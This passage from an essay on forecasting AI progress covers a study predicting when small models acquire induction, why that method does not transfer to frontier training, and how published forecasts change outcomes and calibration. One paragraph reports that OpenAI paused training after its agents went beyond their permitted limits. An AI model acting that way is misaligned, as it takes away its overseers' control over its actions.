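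Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability, to measure how often the alarm went off falsely. It never did in the original language, but it went off in all ten such runs in a language where attending to the preceding symbol was useful for another reason. Requiring early signs of copying behaviour at the same time removed the false alarms.

The fixed delay of 975 steps failed when training ran at a different pace. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the delay 2.27 times as long, so an interval of 825 to 1,125 steps would have missed badly. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. An interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step then contained the point where induction appeared in all 5 new runs. This is a small sample, and a method whose intervals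 contain the true value only 60% of the time would succeed in all five runs 8% of the time.

### Why this doesn't carry over to the frontier

Conformal prediction needs comparable past cases, but a company usually trains a leading model once, and its next model will differ in size, data and training method. Howe's fixed delay failed under these kinds of change, and the conformal guarantee no longer applies when the new case isn't exchangeable with the old ones. In another part of the study, covering 466 runs on other tasks, thresholds fitted in either of two domains did not transfer to the other.

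Published models don't supply the missing repetition. Howe examined five sets of training records from Pythia, a family of open language models, and in all five the model acquired induction after the same amount of training data. The five shared the relevant training settings, so they can't be used to measure how much the timing varies from run to run.

The method also depends on knowing what forms inside a model before the capability appears. Researchers know this for induction, but not for most of the capabilities that worry people. Howe, the study's author, lists these obstacles and says the study doesn't establish that the method works at the frontier. The study covers one capability in models small enough to train on a single graphics card.

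Even a company that overcame all these problems would have a forecast only for a training run already under way, whereas the three models in the example forecast a date that depends on training runs nobody has yet designed or paid for.

### When people respond to a forecast

AI developers and governments may respond to a forecast of AI progress, whereas rain doesn't respond to a weather forecast. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example. Gordon Moore's observation about the number of transistors on a chip became a target that the semiconductor industry planned around, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Past forecast errors for computer chips may therefore understate the errors to expect for a technology without a shared plan.

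Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong by changing how people act. To be calibrated, a forecast must equal the probability that the milestone arrives given that the forecaster has published it. Suppose the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 would be 40% if nobody published a forecast, and publishing p lowers it to 40% × (1 − p/2) because governments become more cautious. The forecaster should publish 33%, since 40% × (1 − 1/6) = 33%. To find this number, she has to know how governments will react.

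Sometimes no published forecast can be calibrated, because publishing it changes the probability of reaching the milestone. Suppose governments would stop development whenever the published probability exceeded 30%. The real probability might then be 10% after any forecast above 30% and 40% after any other forecast, so no forecast would match it.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after its agents had gone beyond their permitted limits. OpenAI was responding to incidents rather than forecasts, but such pauses can still delay a milestone.

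The AI Futures Project assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible, so it doesn't have to predict such decisions. But this makes its forecast harder to score, because if a long pause occurs, nobody can observe when the milestone would have arrived without it.

Excluding cases in which governments pause AI development can bias a test of calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 40% chance of arriving by its deadline if there is no pause, and is correct that 40 would arrive in time. Governments pause development in 20 of those 40 cases because progress is alarmingly fast, and in none of the other 60. Of the 80 cases without a pause, only 20, or 25%, arrive in time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks overconfident.

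It therefore helps to publish the probability without a slowdown, the probability of a slowdown, and the resulting overall probability. The overall probability can be scored whether or not a slowdown happens. Sarma and colleagues suggest going further and forecasting how the timeline would change under different policies, since a government can't learn from a single probability what its own actions would achieve.

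### Publishing probabilities that rest on guesses

The *AI 2027* forecasters have defended publishing probabilities from models whose parameters are partly guesses. They argue that forecasting AI milestones matters, and that no forecast can include all the important factors without some intuitive estimates. Writing the estimates into a model shows readers where a date comes from and lets them change the inputs. Intelligence analysts and successful forecasters also rely on judgement. The modellers accept that more testing would have improved their work, but they expected it to take much longer and not to change the main conclusions.

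One critic reran the modellers' program and argued that two assumptions about accelerating progress almost completely determined the arrival date. He said the modellers should have stated this prominently instead of leaving readers to find out. Other critics worry that pages of calculations make a guess look like established research. Such guesses may also deserve less trust than the judgements of successful forecasters, who can learn from frequent outcomes.

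Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for stating exact predictions that the evidence doesn't support. He argues that researchers do this because both the scientific community and the public reward strong, simple conclusions. He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which researchers make contradictory predictions from different assumptions and each presents a single answer. An example would be three models published with only their median dates. Publishing a distribution is better, but its width can also be an exact number that the evidence doesn't support.

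A forecaster who has no reason to prefer one correlation to another could report the results for all the plausible ones. With correlations from 0.5 to 0.95, the normal curve in the example gives probabilities of 16% to 40% by the end of 2028 and 39% to 47% by the end of 2030. Readers can see from the wide range for 2028 that the probability for that year depends mainly on an assumption. But the forecaster can often judge better than her readers which part of that range is most plausible.

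Part of this disagreement is about how people read forecasts. A detailed model may mislead more people than it informs if most readers look only at the headline date. But even a poor model can help readers who examine its assumptions find exactly what they disagree about.

Published forecasts can also be scored when the outcomes arrive if forecasters fix the target, the version of the test and the scoring method in advance, as Costa recommends. Future forecasters could then use today's guessed probabilities as part of the evidence for choosing a width. The guesses will be useful for this only if forecasters also publish probabilities for many nearer thresholds, because the three-model forecast alone will supply just one outcome.
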